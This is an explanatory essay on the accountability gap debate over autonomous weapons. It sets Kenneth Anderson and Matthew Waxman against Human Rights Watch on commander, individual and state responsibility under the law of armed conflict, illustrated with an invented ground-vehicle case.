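# Kenneth Anderson's answer to the accountability gap argument against autonomous weapons

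## The claim that no one would be responsible

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the international law on how states and armed groups may fight. Its targeting rules require attackers to strike only military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. A soldier who deliberately breaks these rules can stand trial for a war crime. Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody would stand trial if a machine did the same harm. They call this the accountability gap because the law could hold no person responsible for the unlawful harm.

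*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes a detailed legal case that the accountability gap exists. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, reply in a series of joint texts that criminal trials are only one way of making armies obey the law. They also argue that insisting on a human defendant could prevent the use of weapons that would kill fewer civilians.

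### Two ideas of autonomy

The two sides define autonomous weapons slightly differently. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command. One with a human "on the loop" can fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. One with a human "out of the loop" needs no human input. The organisation uses "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference. Human Rights Watch wrote in both 2012 and 2015 that no such weapons yet existed. It treated missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun as precursors.

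Anderson and Waxman start from the definition given above, which the US Department of Defense adopted in November 2012. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, they counted Phalanx and Iron Dome as autonomous weapon systems already in service, though only for defence and with operators who can override them.

In 2015 Human Rights Watch noted that if an operator reviews a robot's specific targets and can veto its strikes, the robot is not the type of weapon under discussion. Part of the accountability gap therefore follows from the definition, which excludes cases with an obvious defendant, a person who knew what the machine was about to hit and had a real chance to stop it. An argument about weapons that fit this definition does not automatically apply to every weapon that meets the American one.

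### The order of the texts

Anderson and Waxman published most of their answer before Human Rights Watch had set out its argument in full. They put the first version of *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman 2012) online in April 2012, and the magazine *Policy Review* published the essay later that year. They listed accountability third among four objections to autonomous weapons and asked who should answer for a machine's mistake: the soldier who let it operate, the commander who chose to use it, or the engineer who programmed it. In a single short paragraph, they replied that judicial accountability after the fact is "just one of many mechanisms" for securing compliance with the laws of war.

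*Losing Humanity* followed on 19 November 2012 and called for a complete ban. Its summary covers accountability in one paragraph, which argues that holding the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself responsible would be unsatisfactory, because it would be difficult and "arguably unfair" to hold the first three liable and nobody can punish a robot. Two days later the Department of Defense issued its directive, which called for review and testing of such weapons rather than a ban. In December, Wittes (2012) recommended the essay from April in *Readings*, a post on the national security blog Lawfare. He had already linked to it while criticising the Human Rights Watch report.

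Anderson announced the Hoover essay in a 2013 post on Opinio Juris, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He explained that the 2012 essay had not mainly been about a ban, since Human Rights Watch had not yet launched its campaign. The new essay, about 12,000 words long, responded directly to the case for a ban. In 2014 Anderson and Waxman wrote "Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems" with the Israeli lawyer Daniel Reisner, on how existing law applies to these weapons and how states might develop common standards for them.

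*Mind the Gap* appeared after all of these, in April 2015. It cites the Hoover essay in a footnote as an example of the view that informal norms could regulate the weapons.

The last text is Anderson and Waxman's *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology*. They restated the objection at more length than in 2012. According to the objection, the soldier cannot be expected to understand the programming, the designers work under a different legal standard, and the planners could not know how the machine would perform in combat. Anderson and Waxman referred readers to the 2013 essay for the longer version of their reply. Their source list includes *Losing Humanity* and web pages consulted in November 2015, but not *Mind the Gap*. The chapter is best read as a later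 statement of a position they had held since 2012, and it does not address Docherty's argument point by point.

### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Docherty goes through criminal law first and then civil law, mostly that of the United States, asking at each point whom a court could reach. Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. An autonomous weapon system could do things that would be war crimes if a person did them with intent, such as directing an attack at civilians or killing a soldier who is surrendering.
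2. International law requires individuals to answer for such acts. States have a duty to prosecute war crimes, and victims have a right to a remedy.
3. The robot cannot answer for them. It has no intentions, international courts try only human beings, and punishment would mean nothing to a machine.
4. The operator or commander would usually escape. A person who sent the weapon out in order to kill civilians would be guilty, but a person who neither intended nor foresaw the killing would not. Command responsibility, a superior's liability for the crimes of subordinates, fits machines badly.
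5. The programmer would usually escape too, having seldom intended or foreseen the particular act.
6. So would the manufacturer, for the same reason, and because civil suits would run into legal immunity and problems of proof.
7. Compensation that the state pays without finding anyone at fault does not fill the gap, because it neither punishes nor condemns.

Docherty concludes that in many foreseeable cases no person would be held responsible for the harm. The threat of punishment would then deter nobody, victims would get no justice, and no court would condemn what had happened to them. She recommends that states prevent this gap by banning the weapons in advance.

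In the first premise, Human Rights Watch uses "criminal act" to mean only the act, without the guilty state of mind that a crime also requires. When a human soldier massacres civilians, the commander may be ignorant of it and innocent, but the soldier can still be tried. If a machine does the killing, there is no soldier to try. Docherty adds that until the commander is on notice, the machine could keep repeating the act with nobody liable.

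The accountability gap argument compares the machine to a soldier who kills civilians on purpose, but soldiers also kill civilians after honestly mistaking them for fighters, which is generally not a war crime. If a machine takes a farmer for a fighter, the closer human parallel may be that honest mistake, for which nobody is criminally punished even now. The gap is new only to the extent that machines would do things for which a soldier would be prosecuted today.

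The conclusion is also narrower than the claim that no one would be responsible, since it concerns harm that nobody intended or specifically foresaw. Docherty accepts that a person who deliberately misused the weapon could go to prison, but says that in most other cases the people involved would "likely" escape. Premises 4 to 6 are predictions about what courts would do, which a lawyer can test against statutes and past cases. Anderson and Waxman mainly dispute premises 2 and 7, which concern what accountability is for. In 2017 they expressly set aside whether individuals could answer for a machine's acts and argued that other kinds of enforcement matter more.

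Docherty concedes in the 2015 report that responsibility "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state", but largely sets state responsibility aside. Docherty insists on individual responsibility because of two purposes of punishment. The first is deterrence, since people weigh the likely consequences of an act before they do it. The second is retribution, which shows victims that their rights mattered. Human Rights Watch also holds that naming a guilty individual keeps blame off a whole people, which helps former enemies reconcile. Payments achieve none of these aims. Docherty considers a no-fault fund like those that compensate people injured by vaccines, but doubts that many governments would agree to one and holds that it would still not assign blame.

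The last step, from the gap to a ban, needs a further argument, because a state might confine the weapons to places without civilians. Docherty answers that armies would not keep to that limit. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that a force could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an unpopulated desert, yet even generally responsible militaries went on to use them widely in populated areas. This is decent evidence that limits on use erode, but it concerns misuse by people, which is where it should be easiest to find someone responsible. In a statement that Harvard Law School published, Docherty also said that the gap "adds to the legal, moral, and technological case" against the weapons, so someone who rejected the accountability argument would still have to answer the others.

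### The philosophical source

The idea of considering each candidate for responsibility in turn and finding none suitable goes back to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots" in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. Sparrow begins with the principle, from the ethics of war, that it is permissible to fight only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the resulting deaths. He then imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He stipulates that the machine did not malfunction and had reasons for what it did.

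Sparrow argues that if the programmers warned the military that the system might attack the wrong targets, responsibility for that risk passes to whoever used it anyway. The more autonomous a system is, the less its makers can predict or control what it does, so blaming them would be like holding parents accountable for what their children do after leaving their care. Sparrow also thinks it unfair to blame the commanding officer for targets that the machine truly selected for itself, even though officers already accept the risk that artillery shells will miss. The machine can't be held responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Since no one could be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

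Human Rights Watch cites Sparrow's paper for the point about punishing machines, and its report follows much the same structure but deals with law instead of ethics. A parliament could narrow the legal gap by passing a statute that made commanders liable for whatever their machines did. Sparrow's objection would remain, because he argued that punishing the commander would be unjust, whatever the statute said.

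Sparrow's argument also depends heavily on how autonomous the machine is, and it is strongest when the machine's reasons are in some sense its own. A vehicle that mistakes a tractor for a tank at a known rate looks much more like the artillery shell, and the case for blaming the officer who accepted that risk is stronger.

### How Human Rights Watch has restated the claim

Human Rights Watch still claims that no one would be responsible, but it has changed much of the surrounding argument. Its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, treats the accountability gap as a breach of the right to a remedy, one of six human rights obligations and principles that the weapons would infringe, and applies it to policing as well as war. The report considers the familiar candidates for responsibility, and its text now includes Sparrow's comparison with parents to support not holding programmers and manufacturers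 responsible. It also raises a new concern that if makers were liable, operators would feel freer to send the weapons into dangerous situations.

The main addition concerns artificial intelligence. Deep learning systems learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They are often "black boxes", meaning that nobody can trace the steps that led to a given output. Human Rights Watch reasons that operators who cannot understand the system cannot predict or prevent its errors, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for them. This argument is good for single decisions but weaker for patterns of error, because a commander who does not know why a weapon picked a particular target may still know how often it picks the wrong one.

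The organisation has also changed the remedy it proposes. In 2015 it wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Ten years later it asked for a treaty that would prohibit systems that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest. By its count, at least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. Its new position is somewhat nearer to that of Anderson and Waxman, who have always wanted rules for particular systems in particular settings, although they reject the prohibitions. The campaign continues, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points to more than a decade of work on the loss of human control over the use of force.

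### An invented case

Suppose an army has an armed ground vehicle that selects and fires on targets by itself. In empty desert, 1 in every 500 things it identifies as a military target is something else. In villages, the figure is 1 in 20. The army has therefore approved the vehicle for empty desert only. The vehicle then kills six civilians.

- **Version A.** The commander sent the vehicle into a village despite the limit.
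- **Version B.** The commander used it in the desert, as the approval allowed, and it failed in a way that no one foresaw.
- **Version C.** The commander again kept to the approval, but the developer had skipped a test that would have shown the fault.

Nobody in any of the three versions wanted to kill civilians, so none involves the deliberate misuse for which Docherty accepts that someone would go to prison. The same six people die in each version. The versions differ only in what the commander and the developer did before the vehicle opened fire and what they knew or could have found out.

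## Whether a commander or operator could be held responsible

International criminal law provides two grounds for convicting an officer whose weapon kills civilians: direct responsibility, for committing or ordering the crime, and command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish a crime by subordinates. Human Rights Watch argues that both would usually fail if the weapon chose its own targets. Anderson and his co-authors point to a duty that commanders themselves owe when they plan an attack, and do not try to show that either ground would succeed. That duty does not settle whether an officer who breaks it can be punished.

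### Direct responsibility

People other than the one who pulls the trigger can be directly responsible for a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court for the Balkan wars of the 1990s, extended direct responsibility to anyone who planned, instigated, ordered or aided a crime. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon could therefore be a suspect without having chosen any target, although the officer's state of mind is harder to prove.

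Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to prosecute people who wilfully attack civilians, or who launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge, so carelessness is not enough. Under its Article 30, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

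Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. In the Galić case of 2003, which concerned the siege of Sarajevo, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so wilfully. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, reads the case law of the International Criminal Court as requiring direct intent for such crimes. Bo expects autonomous weapons to push courts towards tests based on knowledge and risk. The verdict would then depend on whether the user could foresee and understand the danger.

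Human Rights Watch takes the strict view that a person would be directly responsible only if they deployed the robot intending to commit a crime. It reasons that the commander never ordered the particular killing if the robot is more like a soldier, and that the operator probably did not foresee it would hit civilians if it is more like a gun. At most, a court could ask whether deploying the robot in that location amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. If courts follow the Galić judgment, this view is too narrow, because an officer who knew of a serious risk and ignored it could also be convicted.

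A prosecutor might also struggle to show that the officer performed the criminal act. Bo, citing the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, writes that it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the user's act.

The two sides make opposite predictions about evidence. Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers, who both give the machine something like orders, to blame each other. Anderson and Waxman predicted in 2012 that machines would bring more judgments of proportionality before courts. They knew of no court that had convicted a commander over such a judgment made in good faith before the Yugoslavia tribunal's ruling against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, whom the tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted in November 2012. They reasoned that once software helps to estimate civilian harm, lawyers can demand the code and the method behind it, whereas a commander's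 private judgment leaves little to examine. Both predictions are plausible. Records would help a court establish what an officer knew, but only if the army handed them over.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility punishes an omission. The superior need not have wanted the crime or taken any part in it, which makes the doctrine look promising for machines that act on their own. To convict, a court must find that:

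- a subordinate committed a crime;
- the superior had effective control over that subordinate;
- the superior knew of the crime, or had reason to know that it was coming or had happened;
- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish it.

The rule appears in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, Article 7(3) of the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, Article 6(3) of the Rwanda tribunal's statute, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The wording varies, most importantly on the knowledge required. The Yugoslavia statute applied to a superior who "had reason to know", while the Rome Statute applies to a military commander who "should have known".

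Human Rights Watch sees an obstacle at every step, but only the first would defeat every case. The subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its mental element. A machine has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime, and its commander has no crime to be responsible for as a superior. If the machine is equipment rather than a subordinate, the doctrine does not apply at all. Anderson and his co-authors do not answer this objection, and it is hard to see an answer short of changing the law.

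The doctrine still applies between human beings. If a captain commits a war crime by sending an autonomous weapon into a crowded market, a colonel who knew and did nothing could be liable under the ordinary rule, because the captain is a subordinate who committed a crime. The obstacle arises only when no human being further down the chain of command has committed a crime.

The remaining obstacles depend more on the facts. On knowledge, the Yugoslavia tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", and did not convict commanders who had received no such warning and merely failed to find out. Human Rights Watch asks how this would apply to software, and whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot only or about every robot of the same model. It also asks whether a record of mistaking civilians for fighters would give notice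 that the machine might misjudge proportionality too, and whether the answer would depend on how well the commander understood programming.

The report leaves these questions open and concludes that a commander might escape responsibility. The question about other robots of the same model looks easier than the report suggests. One soldier's crimes are weak evidence about the rest of the platoon, but two vehicles running the same software in similar conditions will tend to make the same mistakes. A commander who has read the test results may have better warning of how a vehicle will behave than any officer has about a new recruit.

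Prevention and control are difficult in practice. Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish, and formal authority over a unit does not prove it. Nobody can punish a robot, and it may fire faster than a person can intervene. It may also continue alone after losing its communications link, as its makers may have designed it to do. Judges who know little about robotics may also accept a commander's claim that the robot's behaviour was unforeseeable.

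### The duty on which Anderson relies

The main texts of Anderson's essays from 2012 to 2017 do not invoke command responsibility. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) instead discuss the duty of precautions, the targeting rule that requires an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians. They argue that most precautions are taken when planning the whole operation, including its rules of engagement, and have little to do with what one weapon does in one strike, so for the foreseeable future the duty falls on the officers who plan. Software can help those officers predict harm or choose a munition, but "responsibility for the operation, including the weapons used, belongs to the commander."

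Before using the weapon, the commander must judge how likely civilians are to be present, what military advantage to expect, what the terrain is like, and what the weapon can and cannot do. Anderson and colleagues separate this decision from those the machine makes once it is deployed, and they expect that getting the first right should reduce errors in the second. They do not think the commander needs to understand the machine's inner workings. Soldiers already use equipment without understanding its electronics, and they need only a general grasp of its capabilities and limits. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that a future international instrument could set out what information commanders must have, and what questions they must ask, before fielding such a weapon.

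Unlike command responsibility, this duty makes commanders answer for their own planning, so nobody has to prove that the machine committed a crime. This helps Anderson's case because it avoids Human Rights Watch's strongest objection.

Anderson and colleagues stress that the duty to take "feasible" precautions leaves commanders reasonable discretion, and that others must judge them on the information available at the time, not in hindsight. A commander who planned sensibly has met the duty even if civilians die. Bad planning breaks the law of armed conflict but is not necessarily a war crime, because the Rome Statute does not list failure to take precautions as a separate crime. A prosecutor would still have to prove one of the listed crimes, including its mental element.

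National military law can fill part of the accountability gap. Under Article 92 of the American military code, for example, a court-martial can punish disobedience of a lawful order and negligent dereliction of duty. This would punish an individual, but for a lesser offence than a war crime, and only if the army is willing to try its own officers. The precautions rule in Additional Protocol I does not bind the United States or Israel by treaty, because neither has joined the protocol. The 2014 article acknowledges that neither country had publicly taken a formal position on whether the rule binds it as customary law.

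### The British rule and the doubt of 2012

A simpler solution is to name one person in advance. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that placed legal responsibility for any military activity on "the last person to issue the command authorizing a specific activity". The rule assumed that the military had shown the system's basic principles of operation to be lawful before releasing it for service. The person giving the orders then had to make sure that its use stayed lawful, with some level of supervision over a two-way data link.

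In a footnote to their 2012 paper, Anderson and Waxman doubted that this rule would work as intended. They thought the machines' speed and opacity would push it towards one of two results. Courts might ask only whether the last person had taken due care. Relying on an approved design would normally count as due care, so the rule would protect everyone from being held responsible except in extraordinary cases. Or courts might impose strict liability, holding the person responsible even without fault, but they questioned whether anyone would use such a standard.

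They also doubted the supervision requirement. They wrote that people under pressure tend to trust a machine's judgment over their own, and gave the example of the American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner. The data link could be among the easiest parts of the system to attack, so future weapons might not have a continuous one.

This footnote comes close to Human Rights Watch's own prediction, although Anderson and Waxman reject the group's conclusion. If relying on the design excuses the user in nearly every case, the user will nearly always escape liability, as Docherty says. Anderson and Waxman could accept that because they did not think compliance with the law depended mainly on trials. Readers should therefore not take the 2014 sentence about the commander's responsibility as a forecast of convictions.

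### What changed between 2013 and 2017

The corresponding note in the 2013 Hoover essay does not include the doubt about the British rule. The essay is more hopeful about holding individuals responsible. Anderson and Waxman write that in some cases people could still be "held individually accountable for grossly improper design or deployment decisions". They do not say that a court would punish these people, and they do not name an offence. The "grossly improper" standard would also exclude ordinary errors of judgment.

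They add that training can strengthen accountability. The 2012 Department of Defense directive required the military to train soldiers to operate these systems, including how to decide whether one suits a particular battlefield. The essay does not explain why training should help, but one fairly clear reason is that an officer who has been taught that a weapon fails in towns cannot easily claim ignorance after using it in one. Training therefore gives officers some of the knowledge that Human Rights Watch expects them to lack.

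By 2017 Anderson and Waxman had dropped both points from their discussion of accountability. They begin their reply with the words "Putting aside whether there is a role of individual accountability". This may not be a retreat, since the chapter is a survey and they still expect human commanders to exercise caution and judgment before using the weapon. But in this latest version of his position, Anderson makes no claim about how often a commander would be held to account, so he neither disputes nor concedes Human Rights Watch's view on that point.

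### Control over the decision to deploy

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends the commander's responsibility more directly than Anderson does. In "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), he argues that the case for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that this assumption is false. He also works towards the more general claim that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

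Human Rights Watch partly concedes the point about control in a footnote. It says a commander could prevent the harm by not deploying the weapon, but that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would undermine the advantages of having it. On this argument, the commander had the power to prevent the deaths but, foreseeing no crime, had no reason to use it. If so, Human Rights Watch gives too much weight to the machine's speed after launch and too little to what the commander knew beforehand.

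Himmelreich's argument concerns moral responsibility, so it cannot meet the legal requirements of a crime by a subordinate or proof of intent. It bears more on Sparrow's claim that blaming the officer would be unfair. If commanders have the relevant kind of control, a legislature could justly make them liable for reckless deployment. Strict liability for failures nobody could have foreseen would be harder to defend on this basis.

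### Whether human mistakes go unpunished too

According to Bo, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". Soldiers who make honest mistakes about a target already go unpunished, as do operators of normally reliable missiles that malfunction. Heller expected autonomous weapons to identify targets more accurately than people do. If they did, there would be fewer deaths from such errors for which nobody is held responsible.

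Bo accepts much of the starting point. Criminal cases about the conduct of hostilities are scarce, partly because the law is aimed at intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue other cases. Bo quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how no one ends up responsible even without autonomous weapons. The official who prepares the target may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate. The commander may believe that the information was good and the strike was within the permitted limits, and everyone can blame the intelligence.

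Bo disagrees with Heller about what follows from comparing human and machine targeting errors, and also doubts that anyone can make the comparison. Militaries do not publish good figures on human errors, and a machine's accuracy on test data may not hold in a new war. States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate. Above all, armies mostly use people and machines together. Bo cites a *+972* magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. If such a strike kills the wrong person, it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine made the mistake.

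Bo sees the existing gap as a reason to reform the law, not as an excuse to extend the gap to new weapons. Bo would have courts examine failures of supervision and foreseeable risks across everyone who shaped the system. But a rule that always blames the commander could repeat a mistake found in studies of aviation accidents, where blame stayed with the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying. When Bo wrote in May 2025, no court had tested these ideas, because no prosecutor had yet brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

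Heller's comparison supports Anderson on the limited point that human mistakes also go unpunished. It does not cover acts for which a soldier would stand trial today. It also depends on the machines being more accurate, which Anderson treats as possible and Bo considers doubtful on present evidence.

### The commander in the invented case

In version A, the commander who sent the vehicle into the village did not want to kill civilians, but knew, or could easily have found out, that its error rate there was 1 in 20. If the vehicle fires at 20 targets and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target is about 64%. In the desert, where the error rate is 1 in 500, the chance is about 4%.

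Under the Galić standard, a prosecutor who could prove that the commander knew these figures would have a serious case for recklessness. The case would probably fail in a court that requires direct intent. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor could argue that the commander was aware that civilian deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events, but a 64% chance of hitting something other than a military target is weak support for that. The argument would be stronger for a longer patrol, because the chance rises to about 95% across 60 targets.

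Command responsibility provides no basis for liability here, because the vehicle committed no crime. But the commander clearly breached the duty of precautions by ignoring the weapon's known limits. Anderson and colleagues say that commanders must not deploy these systems in situations for which they were not designed. This is also a very clear example of what the Hoover essay calls a "grossly improper" deployment. The safe harbour that worried Anderson and Waxman in 2012 gives no protection, because the commander departed from the approved use. Even if a war crimes charge failed, a court-martial could punish the commander for disobedience. Docherty's prediction that the commander would likely escape responsibility is therefore weakest in version A.

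In version B, the unforeseen failure in the desert, the commander had no intent and no warning, and took the precautions warranted by the available information. The army had accepted the known error rate for a place where it did not expect civilians. Only strict liability under something like the British rule would make this commander liable, and it would punish someone who had done nothing wrong. Heller would class the deaths with those caused by the malfunctioning missile.

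But the excuse lasts only until the army learns of the failure, because the next officer to send out a vehicle with the same software has a warning that the first one lacked. Docherty worries that the machine could go on killing with nobody liable. How long that could continue would depend on how quickly the army investigated the six deaths and told its other commanders.

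## Whether the state could answer instead

Anderson thinks armies obey the law mainly for reasons other than the fear of a commander being convicted, so his argument does not depend on such convictions. In his view, the state that sent the weapon can answer for the harm whether or not any soldier does. He and Waxman made this argument in two short passages that share much of their wording, one in the 2013 Hoover essay and one in the 2017 chapter.

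### The argument from harm reduction

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Criminal trials of individuals are one of many ways of enforcing the laws of war.
2. Those laws have the most effect, and protect people best, when they apply to a side as a whole.
3. Treating criminal liability as the normal form of accountability could block weapons that would reduce harm in war.
4. It would be unfortunate to give up such a reduction merely for the sake of an "a priori principle" that some human being must always be answerable.

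In 2013 Anderson and Waxman concluded that states should adapt forms of "collective responsibility borne by a 'side' in war". These would work through operational planning, legal reviews of weapons and the justification of their use in particular conditions. They left that proposal out of the 2017 version and instead extended the second premise, adding that the law protects best when a side that breaches it faces "sanctions and pressures".

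The addition matters because much of what Anderson and Waxman call responsibility comes before the fighting, in planning operations well and writing good rules of engagement. An army can neglect those duties without anyone answering for it later, and Docherty asks who answers later. Only the costs mentioned in 2017 address that question, and Anderson and Waxman neither say who would impose them nor give an example of a state that changed its conduct because of them. The Hoover essay comes closest in a passage on shared norms, which they expected to raise the political and diplomatic costs of developing or using unlawful systems. But that passage is about America's adversaries, and it is harder to see who would impose such costs on the United States.

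### If the weapons do not reduce harm

Both texts add the condition "assuming there are any such gains" in brackets. If there are none, the first two premises still hold, since trials would still be only one means of enforcement, but the argument would no longer give a reason to accept weaker individual accountability. The weapons' remaining advantages would be speed, cost and the safety of the army's own soldiers. Human Rights Watch replies that protecting one's own forces is not a goal of humanitarian law, and calls the prospect of robots outperforming people in the necessary judgments "unprovable and unlikely".

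Anderson and Waxman treat that prospect as an open factual question. In 2017 they proposed that the rules should stay neutral between humans and machines and favour whichever causes less harm on the battlefield. Under that test, there is no reason to give special treatment to a weapon that does no better than a human crew, or to remove the person checking a weapon's targets if it does better only with that check.

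The term "a priori" is also not quite fair to Docherty, who wants a human defendant partly because punishment deters. If it does, losing that deterrent would lead to more deaths, which belong in the same calculation as the gains from better targeting.

Suppose human crews misidentify 1 target in 100 wherever they fight. Over 1,000 identifications they make about 10 errors, while the invented vehicle makes 2 if it stays in the desert. If commanders use it in villages for a sixth of those identifications, its expected errors rise to 10 and its advantage disappears. The gains Anderson hopes for therefore depend on keeping commanders within the approved limits. Prosecution might do that, but so might military discipline or technical locks.

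### How a state becomes responsible

The general rules are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as a statement of customary law. A state is responsible when two conditions hold:

- **Attribution.** The conduct counts in law as the state's own. The conduct of its organs does, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.
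- **Breach.** The conduct violates an obligation that binds the state.

The state must then stop the violation, if it is continuing, and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving what the Articles call satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. If circumstances require it, the state must also offer guarantees that the violation will not happen again.

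Article 91 of Additional Protocol I applies the same idea to war. If a party to a conflict violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol, it must pay compensation "if the case demands". It is also responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it is a party to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, whose Article 3 contains nearly the same rule.

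Magdalena Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that a state is responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Some scholars have doubted this because a machine is not a member of the armed forces. Pacholska replies that the law applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, so the relevant conduct is the commander's decision to use the weapon. The commander is an organ of the state, and state responsibility does not require proof that the commander was culpable. It also avoids the obstacle that defeats command responsibility, because the machine need not have committed a crime.

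Pacholska worries that a commander might face charges for a breach caused by a complex weapon that had passed its legal review. Pacholska therefore suggests changing the law for future weapons that can alter their own rules of operation. States would treat such a weapon as their agent, so its conduct would count directly as their own. Nobody has used this approach yet.

### Whether a machine's mistake breaks the law

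Breach is the harder condition to establish because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians. Some read the rule as objective, so an attack on civilians is unlawful whatever the attacker believed. Others hold that directing an attack at civilians implies some intent.

Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the English High Court described the principle as prohibiting "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Pacholska concludes only that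 the view is defensible.

Using a machine might change whether the state is responsible, as an imagined case shows. An automated gun system guards a military base. Villagers carrying machetes flee towards the base at night to escape an armed group, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one variant, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, they wrongly confirm it, and the commander authorises fire. If no further precaution was feasible, Pacholska sees no breach, and so no state responsibility. In the other variant, the system fires without human confirmation. Pacholska finds a breach there because the army had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

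That second result supports Anderson on attribution, since the state is responsible for the deaths. It fits less well with rules that are neutral between people and machines, because the attack is unlawful for leaving out a feasible human check. The result also depends on there being time for that check, and there may be none when the target is an incoming missile.

Docherty accepts in *Mind the Gap* that holding a state responsible may change its conduct. But the concession that such responsibility is easy to assign is correct only about attribution, not about breach. If reasonable mistakes are lawful, neither the state nor the commander will be responsible for some civilian deaths. Pacholska answers that this gap comes from the law of armed conflict itself and exists with human sentries too.

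### What victims could obtain

Victims of even a clear breach may receive nothing, because they seldom have a court in which they can sue the state. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and only with their consent. A bereaved family usually depends on its own government to press the claim.

National courts offer little more. The US government has waived its immunity from civil suits, but Human Rights Watch describes three exceptions that together would block almost any claim over an autonomous weapon. They cover wartime combat, claims arising in a foreign country, and policy choices such as which weapon to buy. Foreign courts seldom help, since the International Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, that states keep their immunity there even for serious violations of international law.

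Anderson and Waxman do not reply to these points in their passages on accountability. They could reply that sanctions and diplomatic pressure don't require a court, but such pressure depends on how powerful the offending state is.

Docherty's other objection is that compensation condemns no one. This is convincing against payments that armies make voluntarily to civilian victims while denying legal fault, but less so against state responsibility, because a judgment that a state broke the law does condemn the state, and satisfaction can include an admission and an apology. State responsibility cannot, however, establish which individual is guilty. Human Rights Watch wants individual trials partly to keep blame off whole peoples, whereas Anderson's "collective responsibility" places blame on the whole side in a conflict.

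The law does not force a choice between individual and state responsibility. Pacholska treats them as complementary, and a government that has paid compensation for an unlawful strike can still prosecute the officer who ordered it. The disagreement is about whether state responsibility is enough to justify using the weapon when prosecution is impossible.

### Making states pay without fault

In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) agrees with Human Rights Watch that nobody would be criminally liable for a serious violation that no person committed intentionally or recklessly, but also thinks autonomous weapons are too useful to outlaw and might prove more humane than soldiers. Crootof proposes a solution from tort law, the part of national law under which people claim compensation for civil wrongs.

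Crootof argues that states should be strictly liable for "war torts," meaning serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. The state would pay without proof that anyone had been at fault. Criminal law suits conduct that a society wants to stop altogether, while tort law also regulates valuable but dangerous activities. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to Industrial Revolution machines, which injured strangers without anyone intending it.

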